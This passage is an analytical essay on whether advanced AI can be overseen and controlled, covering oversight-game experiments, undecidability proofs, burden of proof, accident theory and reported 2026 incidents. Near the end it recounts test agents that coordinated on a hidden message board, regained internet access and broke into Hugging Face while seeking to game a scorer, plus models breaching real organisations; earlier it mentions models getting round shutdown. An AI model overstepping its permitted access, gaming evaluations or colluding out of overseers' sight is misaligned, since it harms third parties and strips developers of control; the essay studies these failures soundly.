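A player rated 200 Elo points below her opponent can expect a score of about 24 per cent. Her expected score falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent, at a gap of 400 points and to about 1 per cent at 800.

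If oversight worked exactly like chess, a large enough gap in intelligence would defeat it. But in some games, extra intelligence stops helping once a player knows the best strategy. Two players who have mastered noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Engels and colleagues used a game in which players take turns adding from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 will beat any opponent. The AI models' results stopped improving once they had found this strategy.

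Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model separate ratings for general ability, for overseeing and for evading oversight. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
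|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is close to useless, even though it looks much the best, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates fell further for larger gaps. By comparison, American regulators require the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

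These figures come from curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to their results, not from direct tests at each gap. The games are simple, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also told the models to behave badly, so a model with bad aims of its own might act differently. A low rate can also reflect a weak monitor rather than a clever opponent. In Wargames, stronger systems were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones, while stronger monitors were better at stopping them. The monitor's weakness therefore mattered more than the other system's strength, and people could improve the odds by changing the task or using a better monitor.

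They could also divide a large gap into smaller ones. In nested oversight, people use a weak model that they trust to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally able, and the target is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. If every point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, the chance of success is

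one step: 9%

two steps: 0.50² = 25%

four steps: 0.76⁴ ≈ 33%

eight steps: 0.85⁸ ≈ 27%

Smaller steps make each check easier, but every step is another chance to fail, so eight steps do worse than four in this example. Even the best chain fails two times in three. The calculation assumes that any model that passes its check is trustworthy and that failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. If the game favours the stronger system from the start, extra steps do not help.

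By October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in its products or everyday operations. Developers had begun to use different techniques, which monitor and restrict AI agents on the assumption that the agents might be hostile. Researchers had described what a safety case based on these techniques would look like, but nobody had produced one for a powerful system that might have bad aims.

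## Proofs that control is impossible, and who must prove what

Better methods might raise the success rates in the oversight experiments, but some computer scientists think no method could ever be good enough, and they offer mathematical proofs. If such a proof succeeded, premise 3 of the design-failure argument would be false, because engineers can't remove a flaw that every possible design shares. The best-known proof builds on a result Turing proved in 1936.

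### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will stop, but one that keeps adding 1 to a total will run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single method that always works out, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

Running the program and waiting is not enough. If it stops, that settles the question, but a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no method works for every program. Suppose somebody had a checker, H, that was always right. A programmer could use it to write a program G, which takes the text of any program P and follows these steps:

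1. Use H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is yes, loop for ever.
3. If H's answer is no, stop.

The programmer then runs G on its own text. If H outputs "stops", G loops forever, and if H outputs "loops", G stops. H is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into a proof about dangerous machines. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

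1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm people.

The first step hurts nobody, because T runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches the second step, which happens only if T stops. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. They could do this for any T and any I, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nobody can solve it, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

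Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program that any computer can run, and that at least one thing it can do is harmful. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, announced the result under a blunter headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

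*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example, a program that must never open a certain safe. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it through every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut, but infinitely many numbers remain. Watching the program could reveal that it breaks the rule, but could never prove that it always follows it.

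### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, including harmful ones, such as a program that deletes a hospital's records. So a perfect harm-checker is impossible for laptops too, and people use them anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about smartphones. Nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people are rightly confident that it won't. The researchers reasonably doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but their doubt is not part of the theorem. They also accept that a checker could work with an arbitrarily small rate of error.

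Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that engineers only have to judge the particular programs they write, not arbitrary ones. In the same way, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. An AI system's makers could also build it so that it never runs arbitrary programs. But a program that is predictable in principle may be far too complicated to predict in practice, and the researchers consider this a great potential source of risk.

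Many AI systems now write and run code all day, so it is harder than it was in 2021 to assume that they will not run arbitrary programs. Their owners can still use gatekeeper software to inspect each program before it runs. The gatekeeper does not have to sort safe programs from unsafe ones perfectly, because it can refuse every program that it cannot prove safe. It would then refuse the Goldbach program even if the conjecture is true. In that case the owner would lose the use of one harmless program, but the safe would stay shut.

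It is practical to reject any program that cannot be proved safe. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its kernel, the core that controls the rest of the computer, but only after a verifier has proved them safe. In another method, called proof-carrying code, whoever supplies the program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the computer receiving it only has to check the proof.

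Pérez-Acle measured how many acceptable models such caution can exclude. He tested very simple rules, such as allowing only models that contain no forbidden operation, on every possible small model of a certain kind. The rule for safety allowed 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A cleverer rule would do better. Still, a company that wanted its AI system to be as useful as possible would have a reason to loosen the rule whenever it rejected a model that looked harmless.

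He also tested how often the difficulty arises. Among 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But he could write a program that looks up the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then does the opposite, and this defeated every gatekeeper that tried to save time by not running the program for the full period. So the theorem matters little for ordinary software, and rather more for the case that worries people, a machine that is trying to get past its checks. Even then, the trick defeats only a gatekeeper that must decide every case correctly. A gatekeeper that rejects any program it cannot prove safe would block some useful programs but would not let a dangerous one through.

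### Machines that always stop

Another way round the theorem is to build only machines that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. In principle, somebody could test it on every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. A question of 100 characters takes up 800 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible questions of that length, a number with 241 digits.

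Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each answer as it comes out. A second program, the judge, replaces any answer it rejects with a harmless dummy. The system can then never produce an answer that the judge would reject, whatever happens inside the network. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing a judge that rejects the answers it should.

Their guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. If a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, nothing ensures that the loop will end or that the whole series of actions is acceptable. For example, an agent could send a thousand emails that the judge would approve individually, but that together talk a company into bankruptcy. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, which makes the agent easier to check but less useful. A later version of their paper has the more confident title *Machines that halt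 resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that such a guarantee would not last. A machine that rewrites itself becomes a different program, which the original guarantee does not cover. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Using a second AI system to check the first doesn't help, because the second would need checking too.

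As with the gatekeeper, the owners could allow only those changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions can work but says they sacrifice generality, and he concludes that no AI can be both truly general and permanently certifiable as safe. That conclusion depends heavily on his definition, under which a general AI must be free to modify itself without limit. Most buyers would call a machine general if it could do every human job, even if it needed permission to change its own code.

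### A verified kernel and a trained network

The most famous success of formal verification is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. The halting problem did not prevent this, because the team had to reason about only one program, which they had designed to be easy to reason about.

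The proof assumes that the hardware works, and it covers only what is in the specification. A kernel that meets its specification will still run a program that empties its owner's bank account, if the owner has given that program permission.

For a trained network, the first problem is writing the specification. An engineer can state exactly what it means for one program to stay out of another's memory, because memory consists of numbered cells, but nobody can state exactly what it means for no person to come to harm. Researchers have proved more modest things about networks, for instance that changing every pixel in a picture by less than a certain amount will not change the network's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit". Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't cover a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker changes some pixels by more than that amount.

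The proof would be harder too. Klein's team could work through the kernel one function at a time because each function had a known job. A network's weights aren't divided this way, and researchers can explain only parts of what the weights do. A kernel also receives only requests from a fixed list, whereas an AI agent that answers letters receives whatever people choose to write, and the harm from its reply may depend on what the recipients do next. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification works for restricted tasks such as scheduling trains, but they think similar restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change.

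Engineers could instead verify the container. A kernel like seL4 can guarantee that a program inside it cannot write to memory outside its own area, regardless of how clever the program is or what its weights mean. This may be the best example of what the design view gets right. But the owners built the machine for its answers, so those have to leave the container, and a proof about memory does not prevent them from persuading people to do something harmful. Yampolskiy once suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. That would reduce the danger a great deal, though twenty such answers are enough to pick out one plan from a million.

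### Yampolskiy's wider case

Besides citing the halting problem, Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and unverifiable. A complete explanation of a network's decision would include every number that affected it, which is more than anyone could follow, while a short explanation may omit what mattered. Nobody can predict all the decisions of a more intelligent machine, for the same reason that the owner of a chess engine cannot foresee its moves. The person or program that verifies the machine might also be faulty, so it needs its own verifier, which needs another, and so on without end.

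He is right that perfection is out of reach in all three respects, but control seldom requires it. A mechanic who says a car won't start because the battery is flat has left out nearly everything about the car, but the owner still knows to replace the battery. The chess engine's owner can still predict what its switch will do. Mathematical proofs face the same endless chain of verifiers, yet nobody seriously doubts that there are infinitely many primes. If three checkers each miss one fault in 100, and they err independently, all three will miss only one fault in a million. But they may not err independently, particularly if all three are copies of one AI model.

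The same reply applies to Haider, who argues that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, a standard by which nobody has complete control of a dog. Alfonseca, quoted in Yuan (2021), makes a similar comparison when he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. He also admits that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds human-level AI.

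In 2022 Yampolskiy wrote that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". When his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* came out in 2024, the publisher announced that he had found no proof that AI can be controlled safely. The second claim is much more alarming, but it follows from the first only if anything short of full control is unsafe. Yampolskiy says it is, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. On Lex Fridman's podcast he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

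He has a point about small risks adding up, as they did for the guardrail that let through a thousand slightly risky actions. If the chance of disaster stays at 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for ever is zero. But the yearly risk need not stay the same. Suppose it is 0.1 per cent for the first ten years and then halves every decade. The total risk for all time is then at most

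1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

Two per cent would still be an appalling risk to everyone's lives. But the example shows that imperfect software can provide lasting safety if the risk falls fast enough. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, but no law prevents a risk from falling. Yampolskiy would answer that the machines will keep getting more capable, so the risk is more likely to rise. He may be right, but this is a forecast he hasn't proved.

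Yampolskiy's choice of problem also limits his conclusion. He analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also solve the easier cases. But a proof that the hardest case has no solution doesn't show that the easier cases have none, and Yampolskiy himself grants that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. If people cannot control a machine that improves itself without limit, they may still be able to control one that doesn't, and they could decide to build only that kind.

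Yudkowsky objected years ago to calling the problem impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he compares such claims to old claims that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. The claim that no safe AI can exist covers every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem has a solution but that nobody will get around to finding it in time. He was more worried about premise 4 of the design-failure argument than about whether a safe design exists.

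### Who has to prove what

If neither side has a proof, it matters which side has the burden of proof. Yampolskiy says he has found no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. He adds that computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to an unsolvable class before they put effort into solving it. So he thinks the optimists should have to make their case first.

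The lack of a proof that we can control machines more intelligent than ourselves is a weak reason to stop looking for a way to do it. The Wright brothers flew without first proving that flight was possible, and they learned a lot by trying. The lack of a proof is a better reason not to put such a machine in charge of anything important, just as the Wrights did not start by carrying paying passengers.

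Pinker used the example of killer gerbils to warn that such demands would never end, since anyone with enough imagination can describe a disaster that is not logically impossible. Russell answered that an invented threat differs from a technology that attracts enormous investment.

Both points fit into a simple calculation. Let B be the benefit if a project goes well, L the loss if it ends in disaster, and p the probability of disaster. On average, going ahead is worthwhile only if

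(1 − p)B > pL

If the loss is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, p has to be below about 1 in 1,000. Pinker objects that a storyteller can make L as large as they like, and then even a ridiculously small p is enough to stop the project. This is a real problem with arguments from enormous losses. To avoid it, critics need to support their estimate of p by describing how the disaster would happen and giving some evidence that the first steps are possible.

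Russell's reply gives only part of that evidence. Heavy investment makes it more likely that somebody will build a superintelligent machine, but it doesn't show that the machine would be dangerous, since companies also spend billions on harmless products such as telephones. To show the danger, Russell needs his separate arguments about objectives and off switches, and critics can now add experiments in which models got round a shutdown. There is already more evidence for this danger than for one from gerbils, though it is far from proof of a coming disaster.

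### A bridge, a reactor and a new drug

The builder of a bridge has to show that it will carry its load before anyone drives across. Yampolskiy wants the same order for AI, though nobody asks for proof that a bridge can never fall. The typical target in the European standard for structures is a calculated chance of failure of about 1 in 14,000 over fifty years. The authorities can ignore an objector whose fear has no basis, but not one who points out that wind shook a similar bridge apart, as happened at Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Pinker wants roughly this filter. Russell's point about investment matters little here, because a cheap bridge needs the calculations as much as an expensive one.

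The operator of a nuclear reactor must likewise convince a regulator that it is safe before starting it up. Regulators deal with Pinker's worry by limiting which hazards a plant must withstand. In Britain, for example, they expect a plant to withstand the kind of earthquake that comes about once in 10,000 years, but not every earthquake imaginable. Russell's point fits reactors better than bridges. Nobody has to write a thousand pages about a reactor until somebody proposes to build one, and then it is reasonable to ask for them.

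The burden of proof for new drugs has shifted to the companies that sell them. Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing the government that it was safe. Congress changed this after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to show that a drug works. Trials still provide only limited evidence of safety. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none dies from it, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that it kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this partly because they can withdraw the drug later.

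So for all three, the people who want to build or sell the thing must provide evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Yampolskiy is right that developers should have to provide the evidence, but he asks for much more than anyone asks of a bridge. Pinker is right to want a limit on which disasters count. None of this supports presuming that people will stay in control unless somebody gives a specific reason to doubt it. No inspector presumes that a bridge will stand because its engineers are competent, even though engineers have been building bridges for thousands of years and a collapse usually harms only the people on or under it.

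### The burden in practice

Engineers often present this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case has to state what the system is for, so it doesn't have to show that the system is safe for every use, which would be impossible. A safety case for an AI payroll assistant, for example, could rest mainly on the assistant having no access to the bank account.

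The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

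The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders but doesn't say how they could meet it. LeCun would say that nobody could have proved a turbojet safe before designing one. The signatories could answer that researchers may still study weaker systems, and that if they can't learn enough about a superintelligence that way, they shouldn't build one. The signatories' argument seems better if a failure would be irreversible, and LeCun's seems better if a failure would be no worse than an engine burning out on a test stand.

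By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had accepted part of the burden of proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned training run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also kept many other jobs paused until they met new security requirements. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Developers would then have to make their case before the system is finished, which is earlier than for a bridge. That makes sense for a system that might do harm during training, but it also means arguing about abilities that nobody has observed yet.

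OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It may well have had good evidence by then, but it had chosen the test, run it and judged the result itself, which an oil company can't do with a platform. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a system can do. If such a law included an outside examiner, OpenAI would be in much the same position as the owner of a reactor.

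### Where the two sides diverge

More evidence will settle the dispute only if the two sides disagree about something evidence can resolve. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used AI models to separate guests' arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired opposing arguments and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

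| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides therefore disagree more about how AI will develop and what will follow than about its present state or whether extinction would be bad. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as design versus emergence, meaning whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee. Only six optimistic chains of reasoning used the argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Ten assumed that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is a less safe assumption in 2026 than it was when the podcast began in 2018.

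AI models classified the arguments behind these figures, although two people who checked 200 of the extracted chains had no reservations about 196 of them. Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts. The study maps the arguments but doesn't judge whether they are good.

Its comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy is the most useful part for deciding who must prove what. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new threat, as they have in the past, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. If LeCun is right, builders can gather much of their evidence as they go along, as aircraft makers did, but if Yampolskiy is right, they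 need it before they start.

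## Whether design failures can be corrected in time

When LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about second chances, they are disagreeing about premise 4, which holds that the people in charge will deal with dangerous flaws before the damage is irreversible. To do so, they have to meet a deadline:

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the damage is permanent

For most products, society can survive a design failure and correct it later. A toaster that catches fire may burn a family's kitchen, but the maker can redesign it the next year.

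### Learning from crashes

The safety record of ordinary technology is the best evidence for premise 4. Pinker reports that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits feedback, in which governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and responded with countless regulations, devices and design changes.

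Using jet engines as his example, LeCun told TIME that airliners became extremely safe only after decades of fine-tuning, and that designing a reliable turbojet takes real talent, unlike imagining hundreds of ways one could blow up. TIME's editors added a note to his answer saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why the deaths were hard to avoid. Its makers had tested a section of the cabin through thousands of simulated flights. But they had first strained it at high pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue and the test misleading. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up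 near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked.

The engineers corrected the flaw, and later airliners were safer. But they found it only after two crashes, and their first repair did not address it. The feedback Pinker describes also comes only after accidents, because it relies on accident statistics.

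Suppose a new kind of machine starts with a 1 in 10 chance of a serious accident each year, and engineers learn enough from each accident to halve the risk. They would need seven accidents to bring it below 1 in 1,000:

0.1 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.0008

An industry can survive seven plane crashes. If the accident is a takeover, there may be no second one to learn from.

### When nobody is left to learn

Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2023 article for TIME. According to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post that reproduces parts of the article, he wrote that people who fail at their first attempt to make superhuman intelligence safe cannot learn from the failure because it will have killed them.

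He and Soares compare the task to building a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes them as saying that "the environment that counts is not the environment in which we can test". They accept that engineers sometimes succeed at such projects on the first try, but only with robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think AI researchers lack.

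*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an online essay, uses the example of NASA's Viking 1 to argue that a built-in way to make repairs can itself fail. The lander, which reached the surface of Mars in 1976, was designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could never contact the lander again, so they could not send another update to fix the mistake.

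AI developers also rely on being able to repair a model, by retraining it or switching it off, as long as they control the computers that run it. A flaw that leads a system to interfere with those computers would be like the Viking error, because it would damage the means of correcting it. Most flaws, such as a tendency to give bad cooking advice, don't make a model harder to retrain.

The essay also answers the objection that people will get many tries because they will build many AI systems. The founder of a shoe company can try out dozens of shoes, but has only one try at making the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, a long series of harmless experiments could still be part of a single attempt to keep control. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that people would fail to see trouble coming. A founder who notices that nobody is buying the shoes can close the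 company while it still has some money left.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts a permanent disaster has to explain how the harm starts, how it spreads, why people fail to stop it and why the survivors can't recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Extinction is particularly hard to establish because people live in so many different places and conditions. Permanent disempowerment could instead happen gradually, and then there might never be a sudden disaster to investigate.

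### Warnings from weaker systems

The optimists' best answer to Yudkowsky is that the first AI system to misbehave probably won't be able to take over the world. Weaker systems should fail first, while failures still do little damage. Russell also expects early warnings, even though he thinks the control problem is very hard.

How much time a warning gives people depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a system could do permanent damage only if it could work alone for a hundred times as long as today's systems can. Nobody knows the real figure, so the hundred is only an illustration. The time systems can work alone would have to double between six and seven times to reach that level. If it doubles every seven months, people have almost four years after the warning, but if it doubles every four months, they have a little over two.

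Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same race with a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. A warning helps if people respond by improving control faster than AI improves. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. A growing gap also would not prove that control had become inadequate. But the formula is a reminder that a warning can come too late, even if people heed it, if the systems are improving quickly enough.

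People also have to heed warnings of design failures. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other power stations and promised changes, but had not made them when a reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. *Irretrievability* has a similar example from France, where commanders before the Second World War ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes forest, as it did in 1940.

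Russell and Pinker disagreed about nuclear accidents in their 2020 debate, published by the Future of Life Institute. Russell said that the nuclear industry had also assured people that nothing could go wrong. He thought corruption and corner-cutting might explain Chernobyl, but nobody could call the Japanese industry unsophisticated or careless about safety, and it still had the accident at Fukushima. Pinker thought the public had drawn far too strong a lesson from such accidents. He said that Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, and that even Chernobyl killed only a fraction of the number of people killed every day by the burning of fossil fuels.

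Both men have a point. Engineers who ignore a warning may cause an explosion, and voters who overreact to one may increase pollution from coal. Premise 4 therefore requires people to notice warnings and judge roughly how serious they are. This is difficult when a small accident might be either a nuisance or an early version of something much worse.

### Perrow on normal accidents

Three Mile Island inspired one of the best-known theories of accidents, although Pinker calls the accident "fairly trivial". In March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left those pumps' valves closed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A control-room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought there was too much water in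 the reactor, so they cut the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow noticed that none of these faults was remarkable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make a system prone to such combinations of faults. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a mix-up over exam rooms. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that serious accidents in such a system were rare but inevitable, however skilled its designers.

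A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, too many to test every combination of faults. Adding ten safety devices raises the number of groups of three to 215,820. The devices may well be worth having, but each one can also interact with the other parts, as the misleading light did at Three Mile Island.

If Perrow is right, calling an accident a design failure can be misleading. An inquiry might find that each part was good enough but that the parts combined badly, with no equivalent of the bridge's thin bolts. The mistake may have been to build such a system, or to connect its parts so tightly. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power for this reason. Competent engineers would not be enough to avoid such a failure, because their employers or the government usually decide whether to build.

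Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet they have become extremely safe, which is a difficulty for Perrow's theory that accidents in such systems are inevitable. An inevitable accident could happen once a week or once in a thousand years, and Perrow gives no way to calculate the rate. The rate matters greatly for plane crashes, and it also matters for an AI takeover, because even one takeover in a thousand years might be too many.

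### Leveson on control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more hopeful. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents come from inadequate control. A system is kept within safe limits by a hierarchy that includes software, operators, managers and regulators. Instructions go down the hierarchy and information comes back up. An accident can happen when somebody gives a dangerous instruction, fails to give a necessary one, gives it too late or withdraws it too soon, often because they misunderstand what is happening below them.

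A system can fail without any of its parts breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software each did what their designers expected, but nobody had made sure that they would work together.

Leveson's theory treats nearly every accident as a design failure, but it defines design broadly to include who hears about an alarm, who may stop a test and whether anyone outside the company can intervene. This fits Bryson's view that people remain responsible for what their machines do. It also leaves room for the optimists' hope that accidents can be prevented, but a badly designed organisation can still cause them even if its engineers are brilliant.

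### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, so it had not applied all the safeguards it uses with customers. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its products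 and its customers' data were unaffected.

The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

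OpenAI had several chances to stop them, as its own account of the dates shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July outage remain unaware of how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to the tests | Staff on call advise that the tests need not stop |
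| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that the agents have caused | OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | The agents regain access to the internet and set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity on its own network | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and links them to Hugging Face the next day |

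OpenAI's repairs in early July resemble the first repairs to the Comet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and started again, but the agents found others within about a day.

OpenAI blames both the models and the precautions around them. During training, some agents had increasingly looked for ways to cheat and had been rewarded for it. They kept going when a task was impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent had posted "GO". OpenAI had not used its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

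The company has since isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. It is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It has also clarified who can stop a test. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

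Perrow's theory fits part of this incident. A software installation service unexpectedly connected agents that were meant to be separate, and the agents acted faster than people responded. But the accident is hard to call inevitable, because OpenAI already had a monitoring system that would probably have caught it. Leveson's theory fits better, because one team had seen the warning signs in May, but the people who had to judge the outage in July did not receive the information that would have helped them.

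### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The company blamed tests it had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July. In August it said it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks.

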